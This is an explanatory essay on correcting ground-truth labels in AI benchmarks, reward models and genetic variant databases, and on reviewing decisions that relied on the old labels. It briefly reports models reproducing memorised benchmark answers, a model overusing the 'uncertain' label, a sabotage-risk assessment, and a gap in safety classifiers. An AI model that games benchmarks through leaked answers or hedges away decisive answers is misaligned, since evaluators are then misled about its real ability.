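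Retraining a reward model on revised labels changes its future scores, but not the chatbots already trained on its old ones. Developers also need to train each of those chatbots further with the corrected reward model, or restart training from a version saved before the faulty scores influenced it.

None of these experiments edited a reward model directly, removed the influence of particular labels from a finished model without retraining, or studied a reward model before and after a real change in expert consensus. To study such a change, researchers could start with preference labels made before a dated change in medical guidelines. Experts would relabel the affected pairs, and the researchers would compare retraining from scratch with a short period of further training. They would need to report results for the affected questions separately, because an average over the whole dataset could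 hide a complete reversal on those few.

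## Studies of models that help revise the labels

Experts don't have time to recheck every label, so laboratories and benchmark makers increasingly use AI models to find doubtful labels and propose new ones. They then use the revised labels to train and grade other models. In one experiment, such help raised the accuracy of experts' labels on hidden test items from 61% to 91%. But a mistake that the experts and the model share can go unnoticed, and later models are then scored as correct when they repeat it.

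### The loop in genetics

Geneticists have worked with this loop the longest. Programs called variant effect predictors estimate whether a variant damages a protein, and many of them learn from variants that laboratories have classified in ClinVar. When a laboratory classifies a new variant, it counts the predictor's score as evidence, then posts the classification in ClinVar, where the next predictor can learn from it.

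In *ClinVar and HGMD genomic variant classification accuracy has improved over time*, Sharo, Zou and colleagues (2023) explain how one wrong label can lead to others. The ACMG/AMP rules count it as evidence that a variant is pathogenic if a known pathogenic variant causes the same amino acid change, or a different change at the same position. If the earlier variant is really harmless, the error carries over to the new one. A predictor trained on the wrong label can also pass on the error.

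The 2015 rules limited this risk by letting a predictor's score count only as supporting evidence, worth 1 point in the later points system. Predictors at the time weren't accurate enough to count for more, according to Brotman Baty Institute's *New BBI Study Reveals Need for Gene-Specific Calibration*. But one point can change a variant's class. *OtoVCE* describes an AI system for variants linked to hearing loss. A rule-based program had left 2,389 variants uncertain, and 211 of them were one supporting item short of "likely pathogenic". The study's reference labels listed 207 of those 211 as pathogenic or likely pathogenic, so one more point from a model would have put nearly all of them in the right class. That share would probably be lower for variants that experts also find uncertain.

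AI evidence already decides many classifications at Invitae. *The ten year evolution of Sherloc* reports a simulation that removed the AI-related criteria from 615,341 of the company's recent classifications. The class changed for 129,459 of them (21%). This measures how much the labels depend on AI, not how often the AI is wrong, since removing any useful kind of evidence would change some classes. But anyone who tests a similar predictor on those labels is partly comparing it with predictions like its own.

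ClinVar-BERT, a language model described in BWH Genetics' *Cassa Lab Publishes New AI Study in Genome Medicine* (2026), reads the free-text summaries that accompany classifications in ClinVar. It flags uncertain variants whose summaries contain signs of a definite answer, so that people can review those first. It can only find evidence that someone has already written down.

### Testing predictors on later labels

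A predictor can score well on old variants by memorising their labels. Researchers prevent this with time-split testing, in which they freeze the training data at a certain date and test the predictor only on variants that laboratories classified afterwards.

In *AnnotateMissense*, Muneeb and Ascher (2026) trained a predictor on 132,714 missense variants from ClinVar. It combines 303 features of each variant, including the scores of older predictors and how common the variant is. They measured its agreement with the labels using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

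| Test | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Held-out variants from the same ClinVar data, all features | 0.94 |
| The same, without older predictors and population frequencies | 0.76 |
| The same, without features from tools trained on clinical databases | 0.73 |
| 298,353 variants new to ClinVar, all features | 0.76 |

The predictor still matched 88% of the newer labels, but the ordinary test had made it look much better. One likely reason is that some of the older predictors had trained on variants that Muneeb and Ascher then used as test items. Removing those predictors also lowered the score, but the drop can't show how much of the original 0.94 was circular, because removing them also discards real evidence.

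Muneeb and Ascher call their time-split result "temporal agreement with clinical variant labels" and say it isn't independent clinical validation. The laboratories that classified the newer variants could consult the same population databases and many of the same older predictors that AnnotateMissense uses. If one of those predictors wrongly scores a variant as damaging, its score can push both the laboratory and AnnotateMissense toward "pathogenic", and their shared mistake then counts as a success in the test.

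A time split also has to cover every input to the model. If one input is the score of an older predictor that was trained on a more recent copy of ClinVar than the main model, that score can leak the answers. Language models raise the same problem. In *CGBench*, Queen, Zhang and Zou (2025) tested language models on expert judgments about whether a gene causes a disease. They used only entries dated after 7 July 2024 as test items and drew the worked examples in their prompts from earlier ones. This keeps the answers out of the prompt, but a model trained on later web pages could still have seen them.

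Known labels can improve the accuracy of *aiDIVA*, a system that ranks the likely causes of a patient's rare disease. It put the right variant in its top three in 97.4% of cases collected before its training date, when most of the variants were already in ClinVar or in HGMD, a commercial catalogue of disease-causing variants. The rate was 93.3% for later cases, whose variants were in neither database at training time. A version that used no information from either database reached 83.9%.

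### How consistently language models read the evidence

Language models can also do work that predictors can't, such as reading papers and applying the classification rules. Early tests found that they gave inconsistent answers to the same input. Mass General Brigham researchers ran GPT-4 several times on the same 72 articles about variants, and its answers varied between runs and over longer periods.

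Recent systems look steadier. *RareCollab* (2026), which uses language models to diagnose genetic diseases, found no significant difference in overall performance across five runs. But individual answers can change while overall performance stays the same, and individual answers matter for labels. *All Models are Wrong, Some are Annotated* used GPT-5.2 to label biomedical data files, and repeated runs disagreed on about 4.6% of them. Changing the prompt raised the disagreement to 8% or 9%, and switching between GPT-5.2 and a smaller model raised it to between 11% and 14%.

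A model can also be consistently wrong. *Documenting Trofinetide Treatment Phenotypes in Rett Syndrome with a Dual-LLM Consensus Pipeline* (2026) used two AI agents to find symptoms in patients' notes. The agents agreed on 96.6% of about 60,000 judgments, but higher agreement on a symptom didn't reliably mean a closer match with experts. Agreement between models is therefore a poor substitute for checking some of the labels.

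*VariantBench* (Basharat, Plotkin and colleagues, 2025) gave three models the data for 100 genetic variants and asked them to apply five criteria. One criterion depends on whether a known pathogenic variant causes the same protein change. None of the models could apply it from memory. When the prompt included the answer from ClinVar, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash applied it almost perfectly, while Claude 3 Opus still failed. These are old models, and current ones can search ClinVar themselves, which would fill the gap in their knowledge but also import any errors in ClinVar.

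Even finding the variant in a paper can be difficult. Slides from the National Academies describe a 1998 article that lists the variant now called p.Asp482His as D461H, because researchers then numbered the protein's amino acids differently. Claude Sonnet 4 correctly identified the older name as a possibility but reported that the variant wasn't in the paper. GPT-5 and Gemini found it in a table. A laboratory that relied only on the Claude model would have missed this evidence without knowing it.

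Queen and colleagues tested eight models on evidence that ClinGen's experts had already judged. According to another AI model's assessment, the eight models often misread or invented results even when they put the evidence in the right category. A right answer with a wrong explanation is a particular problem for revision, because the next reviewer will rely on the explanation to decide whether to change the label again.

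Other systems come closer to experts. Science Translational Medicine's *AI-CURA, an automated LLM workflow for high-accuracy genetic variant classification* describes its system as "on par with human experts". *Clinical decision support in hematological malignancies using a case-grounded AI agent* tested an agent on 70 variants found in cancers. The agent gave the reference class for 56 of them. Most of the 14 mismatches were near the boundary between two classes, and the agent never called a variant harmless when experts thought it helped to drive cancer. Experts also disagree with each other near boundaries, so some of the mismatches may not be errors.

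### Audit-then-Score

In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested a procedure that lets models challenge an answer key. They wanted a benchmark for programs that check "deep research" reports, the long documents an AI agent writes after searching the web. One report can contain hundreds of claims, and a difficult claim can take an expert hours to check.

The researchers first measured how well experts do alone. PhD students who had published in the relevant field chose the reports they felt most confident about and judged whether the evidence supported each claim, contradicted it or was inconclusive. The researchers had hidden 143 claims with known answers among the rest. The students knew there were hidden tests and that full payment depended on passing them, but they got only 60.8% of the hidden claims right.

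That figure is probably lower than their accuracy on ordinary claims, because the researchers had planted errors in 120 of the 143 hidden claims. A student who rejected every claim would have scored 84%. If the students recognised all 23 true claims, they caught only 64 of the 120 planted errors. At those rates, they would be about 87% accurate on the other claims in the test set, of which only 27% were unsupported. The students' main weakness was missing errors, which matters a great deal for an answer key meant to test whether programs can find them.

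The procedure, called Audit-then-Score, works as follows:

1. Experts label every claim and give their reasons, which creates the first version of the key.
2. A model, known as the challenger, checks every claim.
3. Where its verdict differs from the key, it submits the new verdict with its evidence.
4. An auditor, who can be an expert or another model, compares that evidence with the reasons for the current label and accepts the change only if the challenger's case is stronger.
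5. The accepted changes create the next version of the key.
6. The researchers score the challenger against the new version.

Huang and colleagues ran three rounds with the original experts as auditors and a stronger challenger each time. DeepFact-Eval is their own fact-checking agent.

| Round | Challenger | Key's accuracy on hidden claims | Claims needing expert work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 60.8% | 621 |
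| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% | 361 |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 85.3% | 247 |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% | 182 |

The three audits together took about a third of the experts' time, and the original labelling took the rest. Experts were much better at judging an argument about a claim than at checking the claim from scratch. Some of the improvement may come from looking at a doubtful claim a second time, because the experts audited their own earlier labels.

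The procedure also still worked when the researchers changed it. In a replay where experts audited a random three-quarters of the disputes, final accuracy was 89.5%. It was 85.3% with half the disputes and 76.2% with a quarter. When a human and an AI auditor had to agree on every change, final accuracy was 90.2%. This stricter rule made little difference because it blocked good revisions as well as bad ones.

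Models could also act as auditors. When a model judged between its own verdicts and another model's, the resulting labels were better than the other model's alone. A weak model auditing a strong one did about as well as a strong model auditing a weak one. Huang and colleagues conclude that the results are limited more by the evidence the challengers find than by the auditor's skill.

### How a key drifts toward its challengers

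Audit-then-Score misses mistakes that the key and the challenger share, as do the benchmark audits that start from disagreement. After many rounds of this, the key could become mainly a record of strong models' answers.

Results that match the first audit allow an estimate of the size of the problem. The experts had mislabelled 56 of the 143 hidden claims. The model got 40 of those right and persuaded the experts on 32. Both were wrong on the other 16 mislabelled claims, and those labels stayed wrong. The model also wrongly challenged 23 correct labels, and the experts gave in on 4. If each verdict is either "supported" or "not supported", as when the researchers score fact-checking programs, these counts yield three different scores for the model.

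| Scored against | Model's score |
|---|---|
| The true answers | 73% |
| The experts' original labels | 56% |
| The labels after the audit | 81% |

The original key understated the model's accuracy by 17 points, and the revised key overstated it by 8. The revised key is closer to the truth but favors the model that helped write it. A rival that correctly answered the 16 items with shared errors would lose points on them.

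Later challengers can expose some of these errors. The first audit left 28 of the hidden claims mislabelled, including the 16 shared errors, and the third left 13, so the second and third audits must have corrected at least three of the 16. But this depends on the next challenger not sharing the mistake, and it is more likely to share it if it has trained on the revised key or comes from the same family of models.

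Huang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated updates could tune the benchmark to the reasoning style and search habits of the models involved. They plan to rely mainly on AI auditors and have experts recheck the key whenever more than 5% of its verdicts have changed. They will also keep testing the key on the hidden claims and state which version each score refers to. However, a shared error changes no verdicts, so it would not count towards the 5% that triggers an expert recheck.

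### Hiding the answers from the judge

A judge who can see the current label may defer to it, and one who can see the model's answer may be persuaded by it. Hiding both prevents this, but it also removes the model's evidence, which made the experts in the DeepFact experiment more accurate. Those experts could see both the label and the answer, although the researchers didn't tell them how good each model was.

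Huang and colleagues applied DeepFact-Eval to SciFact, an older set of scientific claims, and found 29 disagreements between the model and the benchmark's labels. They set aside 12 because the benchmark's own evidence didn't support its label. For example, SciFact labeled the claim that the gene CHEK2 "is not associated with breast cancer" as supported, but the study it relied on had only ruled out a convincing link for common variants. For the remaining 17, experts compared the two explanations without knowing which came from the model. They preferred the model's explanation on four and the benchmark's on six, and couldn't decide on seven.

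The model did much better on ExpertQA, another older benchmark, where experts who saw neither the old label nor the model's answer agreed with the model on 28 of 30 disputed claims. But the experts could use search engines and AI tools, which may have led them to the same sources and mistakes as the model. The benchmarks also differ in other ways, so the gap between four out of 10 and 28 out of 30 doesn't show how much hiding the answers matters. In the MedCalc-Bench relabelling, physicians who saw neither label favored the AI-assisted one in most cases, so blind judges sometimes confirm a model's revisions.

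The SciFact method looks like the best option when a judge needs the evidence to decide. It shows the judge each argument but hides who made it.

### Using models from several developers

A second judge is useful only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If each is wrong on 10% of items and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on about 1%. If half of each judge's errors come from a shared cause, such as the same faulty source, both will be wrong on at least 5%.

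*Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (2026) studied how software for AI agents recovers from failures. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, models from different developers, rated the same 50 systems without seeing each other's ratings or those from an earlier study. They gave identical ratings on 298 of 400 questions about recovery features, but agreed on only 21 of the 50 ratings of how much real-world use the evidence showed. AI agents then helped settle the ratings that needed review, and the author checked every final label against the evidence.

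Using models from two developers is sensible because it exposes disagreements that repeated runs of one model would miss. For the 1998 article, it would have revealed that the variant appeared under another name. But models from different developers learn from much of the same public text. If ClinVar contains a wrong label, all of them may have learned it, and a third or fourth judge would add little.

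### Checking labels that nobody disputes

Random checks of undisputed items are the most direct way to look for shared errors. The review in the study of agent software included 30 ratings on which both models had agreed. A sample that small can reveal a serious problem but can't rule out a moderate one. If a reviewer checks 30 items and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 10%. If the reviewer finds none in 300, the upper limit falls to about 1%.

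The effort is worthwhile because undisputed items can contain many of the errors, as they did in Land and Bikel's audit. But experts like those in the DeepFact study could miss a large share of these errors if they worked alone.

Hidden items avoid that problem because the researchers know the answers in advance. They also reveal errors that the expert and the model share, which is how Huang and colleagues could count the 16. But planted errors resemble mistakes somebody has already thought of, so they may not show how a key fares when everyone involved, including the people who wrote the test, shares a misconception.

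### Evidence from outside the loop

Laboratory experiments can test a genetic variant without relying on earlier classifications. FuncVEP is a family of predictors trained on laboratory measurements of how variants affect proteins, to avoid learning from clinical labels. Geno'X's *Missense variant interpretation* (2026) reports that FuncVEP outperformed 48 existing predictors, raising accuracy from 78.8% to 84.6% on laboratory benchmarks and from 90.1% to 92.4% on clinical ones. The clinical result is especially useful because a predictor that wasn't trained on clinical labels has less opportunity to repeat their errors.

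Even so, FuncVEP isn't completely independent of human and AI judgments. Its supplement, *Prediction of human missense variant effects from functional evidence*, explains that a language model selected some of the training data. The researchers trained the model to recognise written submissions that cited laboratory evidence for or against damage, and it found 10,017 missense variants. The model was 97% accurate, so if that rate held, about 300 of those variants have the wrong label. Another limitation is that experiments measure a variant's effect on a protein, which doesn't always match its effect on a patient.

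The genomes of healthy people provide another outside check on the labels. Sharo and colleagues searched the genomes of 2,504 adults for combinations of variants that, if the labels in ClinVar or HGMD were correct, would cause a metabolic disorder that doctors screen for at birth. These disorders affect about 1 in 3,200 newborns and are often severe in childhood, so the researchers expected to find fewer than one affected person. Nearly everyone they found with such a combination probably had a mislabelled variant.

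Both databases improved over the six years studied, but HGMD's labels still implied about a hundred times as many affected people as ClinVar's. Pathogenic labels had changed six times as often in ClinVar as in HGMD, and Sharo and colleagues think this is probably why ClinVar had fewer false alarms. This is encouraging evidence that errors don't have to pile up in a loop between labels and predictors, at least when people keep revising the labels. But the study covers a small group of well-studied genes in a period that ended in 2020, and its method can't detect harmful variants that laboratories wrongly call harmless.

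Few AI benchmarks have an equally independent source of truth. A computer can check a formal proof or run a program, and a biopsy can confirm or refute a diagnosis made from a photograph. For claims in research reports, however, the outside evidence is mostly other published work, which the challenger and the auditor will both have read.

### Leaving some labels uncertain

Sometimes the evidence doesn't settle a dispute. The experts who compared explanations for SciFact couldn't decide in seven of 17 cases. In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026), reviewers with PhD-level training checked what 10 articles reported about lab-grown brain tissue, and they agreed on only half of the judgments about how the tissue functioned. If the key must give a definite answer to such questions, a model's confident answer can be accepted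 just because the other side has no stronger argument.

An "uncertain" class, like the ones in genetics and HLE-Verified, lets the auditor reject the old label without accepting the new one. DeepFact lets experts mark a claim as inconclusive, but its scoring groups those claims with the false ones, so a program gets the same credit for identifying an inconclusive claim as for identifying a false one.

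When a test leaves out uncertain items, its results may be a poor guide to a model's accuracy on those items. Muneeb and Ascher had to exclude uncertain variants when they trained and tested AnnotateMissense, because there was no definite answer to compare with. But about 86% of the missense variants in ClinVar are uncertain, according to the Brotman Baty Institute, and those are the ones laboratories most need help with.

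Models can also overuse the "uncertain" class. In VariantBench, Claude 3 Opus called about 87% of the pathogenic variants uncertain, even when the prompt gave it the decisive evidence. Benchmark makers who let models propose "uncertain" therefore need to check a sample of those labels too. Otherwise, the answer key could have fewer wrong labels but also lose many correct ones.

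## Cases in which past scores and decisions were reopened

The clearest example of an organised correction of past decisions comes from kidney medicine. After American transplant authorities banned a formula that treated Black patients differently, hospitals credited more than 14,300 Black candidates with extra waiting time, an average of two years each. The AI cases are smaller. Publishers have corrected or retired benchmarks, and developers have changed published safety findings, but they have mostly left others to work out which earlier decisions relied on the old results.

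### Who looks after a benchmark

*Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with five people who had built safety benchmarks, which test whether a model does harmful things such as producing hate speech. The developers often didn't know whether anyone used their work. One had posted his benchmark on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, and presented it at a conference, but never found out whether any company had adopted it. He had planned to keep improving it but lost the incentive. Another said an update would need new data that were hard to get.

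Only one of the five developers regularly updated his benchmark. He set an expiry date for each dataset, mainly because he expected models to be trained on his prompts as soon as he published them. The other four had changed nothing since publication and had no plans to. Several developers accepted that the meaning of "harmful" changes over time and between places, but they worried more about leaked test items and near-perfect scores.

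Those who worked in industry checked their own companies' products with internal tests, user logs and deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave, rather than with published benchmarks. They updated these checks constantly because real decisions depended on the results.

The study recruited only five people, through the researchers' own contacts and social media, so it can't show how common any of this is. Li and colleagues also found that the field has no settled norms for when to revise or retire a benchmark. Software libraries, by contrast, have version numbers and notices that warn users when a release is out of date. Li and colleagues suggest that a standards body such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology could collect information about who uses each benchmark and pass it back to the developers. A cheaper first step would be a mailing list that people can join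 when they download the benchmark.

Cost is becoming a weaker excuse for not looking for suspected errors. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses AI models to compare a task's instructions, reference solution, grading program and software environment. Auditing 50 complex tasks with five models cost less than $15. The system found 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that nine subject experts had helped to check. The benchmark's makers confirmed all 12. In one task, the reference solution read a different file of heart recordings from the one named in the instructions.

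They also tested the system on 50 bioinformatics tasks from BIXBench, a benchmark that had passed an independent review before publication. Experts had since rechecked those tasks and revised 17 of them. Together, the five models identified 20 of the 24 problems behind the revisions. People still have to judge whatever the models flag, so most of the remaining work is expert review.

### Freeze, version or retire

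A publisher who finds errors can leave the answer key alone, issue a new version, or withdraw the benchmark.

The best argument for freezing an answer key is that old scores stay comparable with new ones. Some older models can no longer be run, so their scores on the original key are the only ones available. If errors in the key lower every model's score by about the same proportion, a frozen benchmark can still show which model is better and how fast models are improving.

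Epoch AI comes close to this policy with SWE-bench Verified, the set of software repairs. It labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page but still runs it, using 484 of the 500 tasks. The label is sensible because it warns people who don't know about the errors. However, keeping the same tasks doesn't guarantee comparable scores. Epoch AI significantly upgraded its scaffold, the software through which a model works on each task, in February 2026, so a model could score higher after that date without being any better at programming.

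Numbered versions suit a benchmark whose errors people can correct. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (Zhang, 2026) changed 106 entries, or about 10%, in a set of 1,082 questions about long documents such as financial reports and product brochures. A public record of each change gives the original entry, the correction and, in all but 13 cases, the page or arithmetic that justifies it. The original file is available alongside the new one.

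One question asked how much Amazon's allowance for returned goods had changed between 2016 and 2017. The answer key gave 60.3%, but the allowance had fallen from 156 to 62, so the correct answer was −60.3%. Anyone can quickly check this correction, and being able to check matters more when a correction depends on judgment. A question about a company's "total debt" had several defensible answers, depending on whether leases counted. Zhang first reworded it to cover all debt plus all lease liabilities, then noticed that this included $41 million of short-term borrowing that appeared only in a note. The final wording lists the balance sheet lines to count. A record of each change lets others find errors that a revision may introduce.

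Zhang also replaced the old grader, which compared strings and marked 1,358,000 wrong if the answer key had 1358000. An AI model now judges whether an answer means the same as the key, so scores on the new version are not comparable with published scores on the old one. A user who still has a model's answers can separate the effect of the new grader from that of the revised key by using the new grader to grade them against the old and new keys.

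The corrections may also favor some systems over others. Zhang looked for errors among questions that one document-reading system had answered confidently but that were marked wrong. Correcting the answer keys for those questions mostly helps that system and others that answer similarly. Zhang acknowledges that the error rate across the whole benchmark is still unknown. In about 95 further cases, a capable system disagreed with the key, but Zhang couldn't prove the key wrong and kept the old answer.

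Retiring a benchmark makes most sense when correcting its answer key wouldn't fix the problem. OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified in 2024, when software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from an earlier benchmark and kept 500. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and it advised other developers to stop too.

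OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct repair didn't need. One task's tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the instructions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the task description.

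Those percentages imply about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the full benchmark. If no model could pass them honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. Repairing the 82 tasks would not remove memorized answers from models. OpenAI found that its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which adds about 6 points to its score. In its reasoning on one of them, it recalled an unstated requirement from the software's release notes.

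The best argument for retiring a benchmark is that a well-known but misleading score does harm for as long as people quote it. But the replacement may have faults too. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, although it still found some signs of leaked answers there, fewer and milder than in the old benchmark.

Versioning, which Epoch AI used for FrontierMath, is usually the best choice for a benchmark that influences decisions. Freezing is fine for a historical series that carries a clear warning. Neither approach helps much once the benchmark's answers have leaked.

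None of the three policies covers decisions already made. When OpenAI launched the benchmark, it said in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) that the ability to complete software tasks autonomously was a key part of its "Medium" risk level for model autonomy. Tests that reject correct work make a model look less capable than it is, so a safety assessment could underestimate its risk. In its 2026 announcement, OpenAI recommended a new benchmark but didn't discuss whether any earlier risk rating should be reviewed.

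### Anthropic's August risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 covered, among other dangers, the possibility that AI would greatly speed up AI research. Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for this, which the company had updated since its previous report. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the threshold requires that Anthropic observe or expect capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and that AI be a plausible cause.

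METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had access to a private version of Anthropic's Risk Report and other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already.

Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions. Combined with what Anthropic and METR said in November, they give this sequence:

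| Date in 2026 | Source of the statement | Position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public report | AI makes research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| August | Anthropic's private report | Best estimate just below 2, but exceeding 2 is plausible |
| Early November | Anthropic's share-offering documents | It "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR | Progress is about twice as fast as before, and the July models may have crossed the threshold |
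| 10 November | Anthropic's amended share-offering documents | It has met the threshold |

METR calculated that one of the indicators in the private report implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was literally consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but this part of the criticism doesn't depend on hindsight, because the wording left out doubts that Anthropic already had.

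Later evidence did change the estimate itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that one Anthropic document in September put the speed-up at 1.5 or more and another at about 1.7. Adding recent unreleased models raised the figure to about 1.9.

Even that figure can't show whether Anthropic was above or below 2. According to Brinsa, its confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable assumptions gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR staff said that a true rate of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised them. A laboratory could report a genetic variant this close to a boundary as uncertain, but when a threshold allows only "met" or "not met", a small change in wording or data can reverse the result.

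On 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models", rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows either basis, so Anthropic could declare the threshold met without withdrawing its August conclusion. The statement left open whether the July models had crossed it. Speaking personally, Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

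Outsiders can't easily check who is right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because the details could help other developers speed up. That may be a good reason, but outsiders can't repeat the re-evaluation without that evidence. Press coverage also dropped some of the finding's qualifications. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) described Anthropic as developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, but METR's estimate covered only well-specified tasks.

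### Other safety findings that changed

METR had also criticised Anthropic's previous report, the February edition. METR (2026) judged that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its conclusion about automated research, which rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. It also thought the argument overlooked the chance that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. Anthropic planned changes to the report, and METR (2026) published two reviews, one of the original text and one that took the expected changes into account, with an appendix on the differences.

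METR also published two reviews of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, one covering the version of 11 February and the other a version it received on 3 March (METR, 2026). Keeping the earlier review public lets readers see whether METR changed its mind or Anthropic changed its argument.

Anthropic also revised a past finding about chemical and biological weapons. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests. It then raised its rating of the risk from known types of weapon, though to no higher than "low". Unlike the dispute over research speed, this revision changed the rating for a past period.

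A new rating is only part of a look-back review, which is an organised search for past decisions that may be wrong in light of a revision. In a case like this, the review would also search the conversations from those eleven months, if the company still has them, for requests that the classifiers should have caught.

### The kidney waiting list

Doctors use the level of creatinine, a waste product, in the blood to estimate how well the kidneys work. Older formulas raised the estimate for Black patients by about 16% or 21%, so the same blood test result made their kidneys look healthier. Adults in the United States who aren't on dialysis can start building up waiting time for a transplant once the estimate falls to 20. A Black patient with an unadjusted estimate of 18 would have had an adjusted estimate of about 21, and would have had to become sicker to qualify.

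The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which sets the rules for the waiting list, banned race-based formulas in July 2022. Starting in January 2023, it also gave hospitals a year to review the cases of patients already on the list. Hospitals had to tell all their kidney candidates about the change, search the records of Black candidates for evidence that they would have qualified earlier, submit corrected dates, and tell those candidates the outcome. About 90,000 people were on the kidney list at the time, so the first notice went to far more people than those whose dates might change.

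By mid-March 2024, hospitals had corrected the waiting times of more than 14,300 Black candidates, by an average of two years, according to figures that the United Network for Organ Sharing gave to the Associated Press. One of them, Jazmin Evans, learned from her hospital that she should have joined the list in 2015, not 2019.

The review worked partly because hospitals could put an old creatinine result into a new formula and find the date on which the patient would have qualified, without repeating the test or consulting an expert panel about each person. The network also set a deadline and made each hospital responsible for its own candidates, whereas guidance on genetic results often leaves re-evaluation to the laboratory's discretion.

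The correction couldn't help patients whose old blood tests nobody could find, those who had died waiting, or those whose doctors had never referred them because their kidneys looked healthy enough. It also affected people whose own dates were already correct, because kidneys are scarce and moving some candidates up the list moves others down. A benchmark publisher who corrects a score faces a much milder version of this problem when another model loses first place.

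### Medical-device guidance and the EU AI Act

Neither American device guidance nor the EU AI Act sets out a look-back procedure like this one for AI. In draft guidance from January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration asked makers of AI-enabled devices to explain how they had established the "reference standard", its term for the ground-truth labels used in testing. The draft gave no procedure for reviewing a device's earlier outputs if experts later revise that standard.

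The EU AI Act requires the data behind high-risk systems to be, "to the best extent possible, free of errors". Providers must monitor their systems after sale. If they have reason to think a system breaks the rules, they must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it and inform the organisations using it. A serious revision of the ground truth could trigger those duties, but the Act doesn't mention revised labels, so a provider could argue that its training data were free of errors because they matched expert opinion at the time.

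The Act requires providers to keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months, which may be too short for a look-back review. In the large genetic cohorts, the typical reclassification came more than a year after the first result. A provider that deleted its logs after six months would have no list of the people affected.

### Reasonable then, right now

People who reopen a past decision need to ask both whether it was reasonable given the labels available at the time and whether it should stand now, because the answers can differ.

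A Nashville patient had both breasts removed because a laboratory had labelled her TP53 variant "likely pathogenic". Her surgeons' advice may well have been reasonable, because the label supported it, but the clinic was still right to withdraw that advice when the label changed. A laboratory might also misread its own file and reach the correct class by luck. The patient's treatment should then continue, but the laboratory should find out how it made the error, because the same error could give the next patient the wrong class.

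Whether the decision was reasonable matters for blame, compensation and preventing similar mistakes. What to do for the person now depends on the current label and on what anyone can still change. If people confuse these questions, a hospital that fears blame may refuse to reopen a decision that was reasonable but is now wrong, and a critic may treat every revision as proof of negligence. The transplant network avoided this by basing the correction on a recalculation, so nobody had to prove that a particular doctor had acted badly.

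A fair judgment of the original decision depends on the label as it stood on that date, the confidence attached to it, and what the decision-maker should have known. The 90% confidence behind "likely pathogenic" may be enough for extra screening but not for every irreversible operation. If a laboratory had already changed a variant's class, as it had for the 26 patients in *Imprecision medicine*, the old label is a poor defence for anything the laboratory did afterwards, though it may be a good defence for a doctor whom nobody had told about the change.

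The same approach applies to a hospital that chose an AI model because of its benchmark score. If the benchmark's publisher had given no sign of errors, the choice may have been sensible. Whether to keep the model depends on how it performs on the corrected benchmark, or preferably on the hospital's own cases, and on the cost of switching.

### Choosing which decisions to review

Suppose that an AI system has given 100,000 verdicts and that a label revision affects 3% of them. Reviewers look at those 3,000 cases again and change a tenth of the verdicts. Half of the changed decisions can still be undone. The number of useful corrections is

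100,000 × 3% × 10% × 50% = 150

Suppose 3,000 reviews produce 150 useful corrections, or one for every 20 reviews. At $50 per review, the total cost is $150,000, or $1,000 per useful correction. Whether that is good value depends on what the verdicts were about. These figures are all invented, but a real review would need to estimate the same quantities.

| Invented example | Share still reversible | Useful corrections from 3,000 reviews | Cost of each |
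|---|---|---|---|
| Posts wrongly removed from a forum | 100% | 300 | $500 |
| Patients wrongly told they needed no follow-up scan | 50% | 150 | $1,000 |
| Patients who had an unnecessary operation | 2% | 6 | $25,000 |

Restoring an old forum post is easy but rarely worth $500, while finding a cancer would be well worth $1,000. The operations are harder to judge because the table counts only reversible decisions. A patient who had an unnecessary operation may still benefit from stopping further treatment, and relatives may avoid the same operation. These patients should therefore hear about the revision even if their operations can't be reversed.

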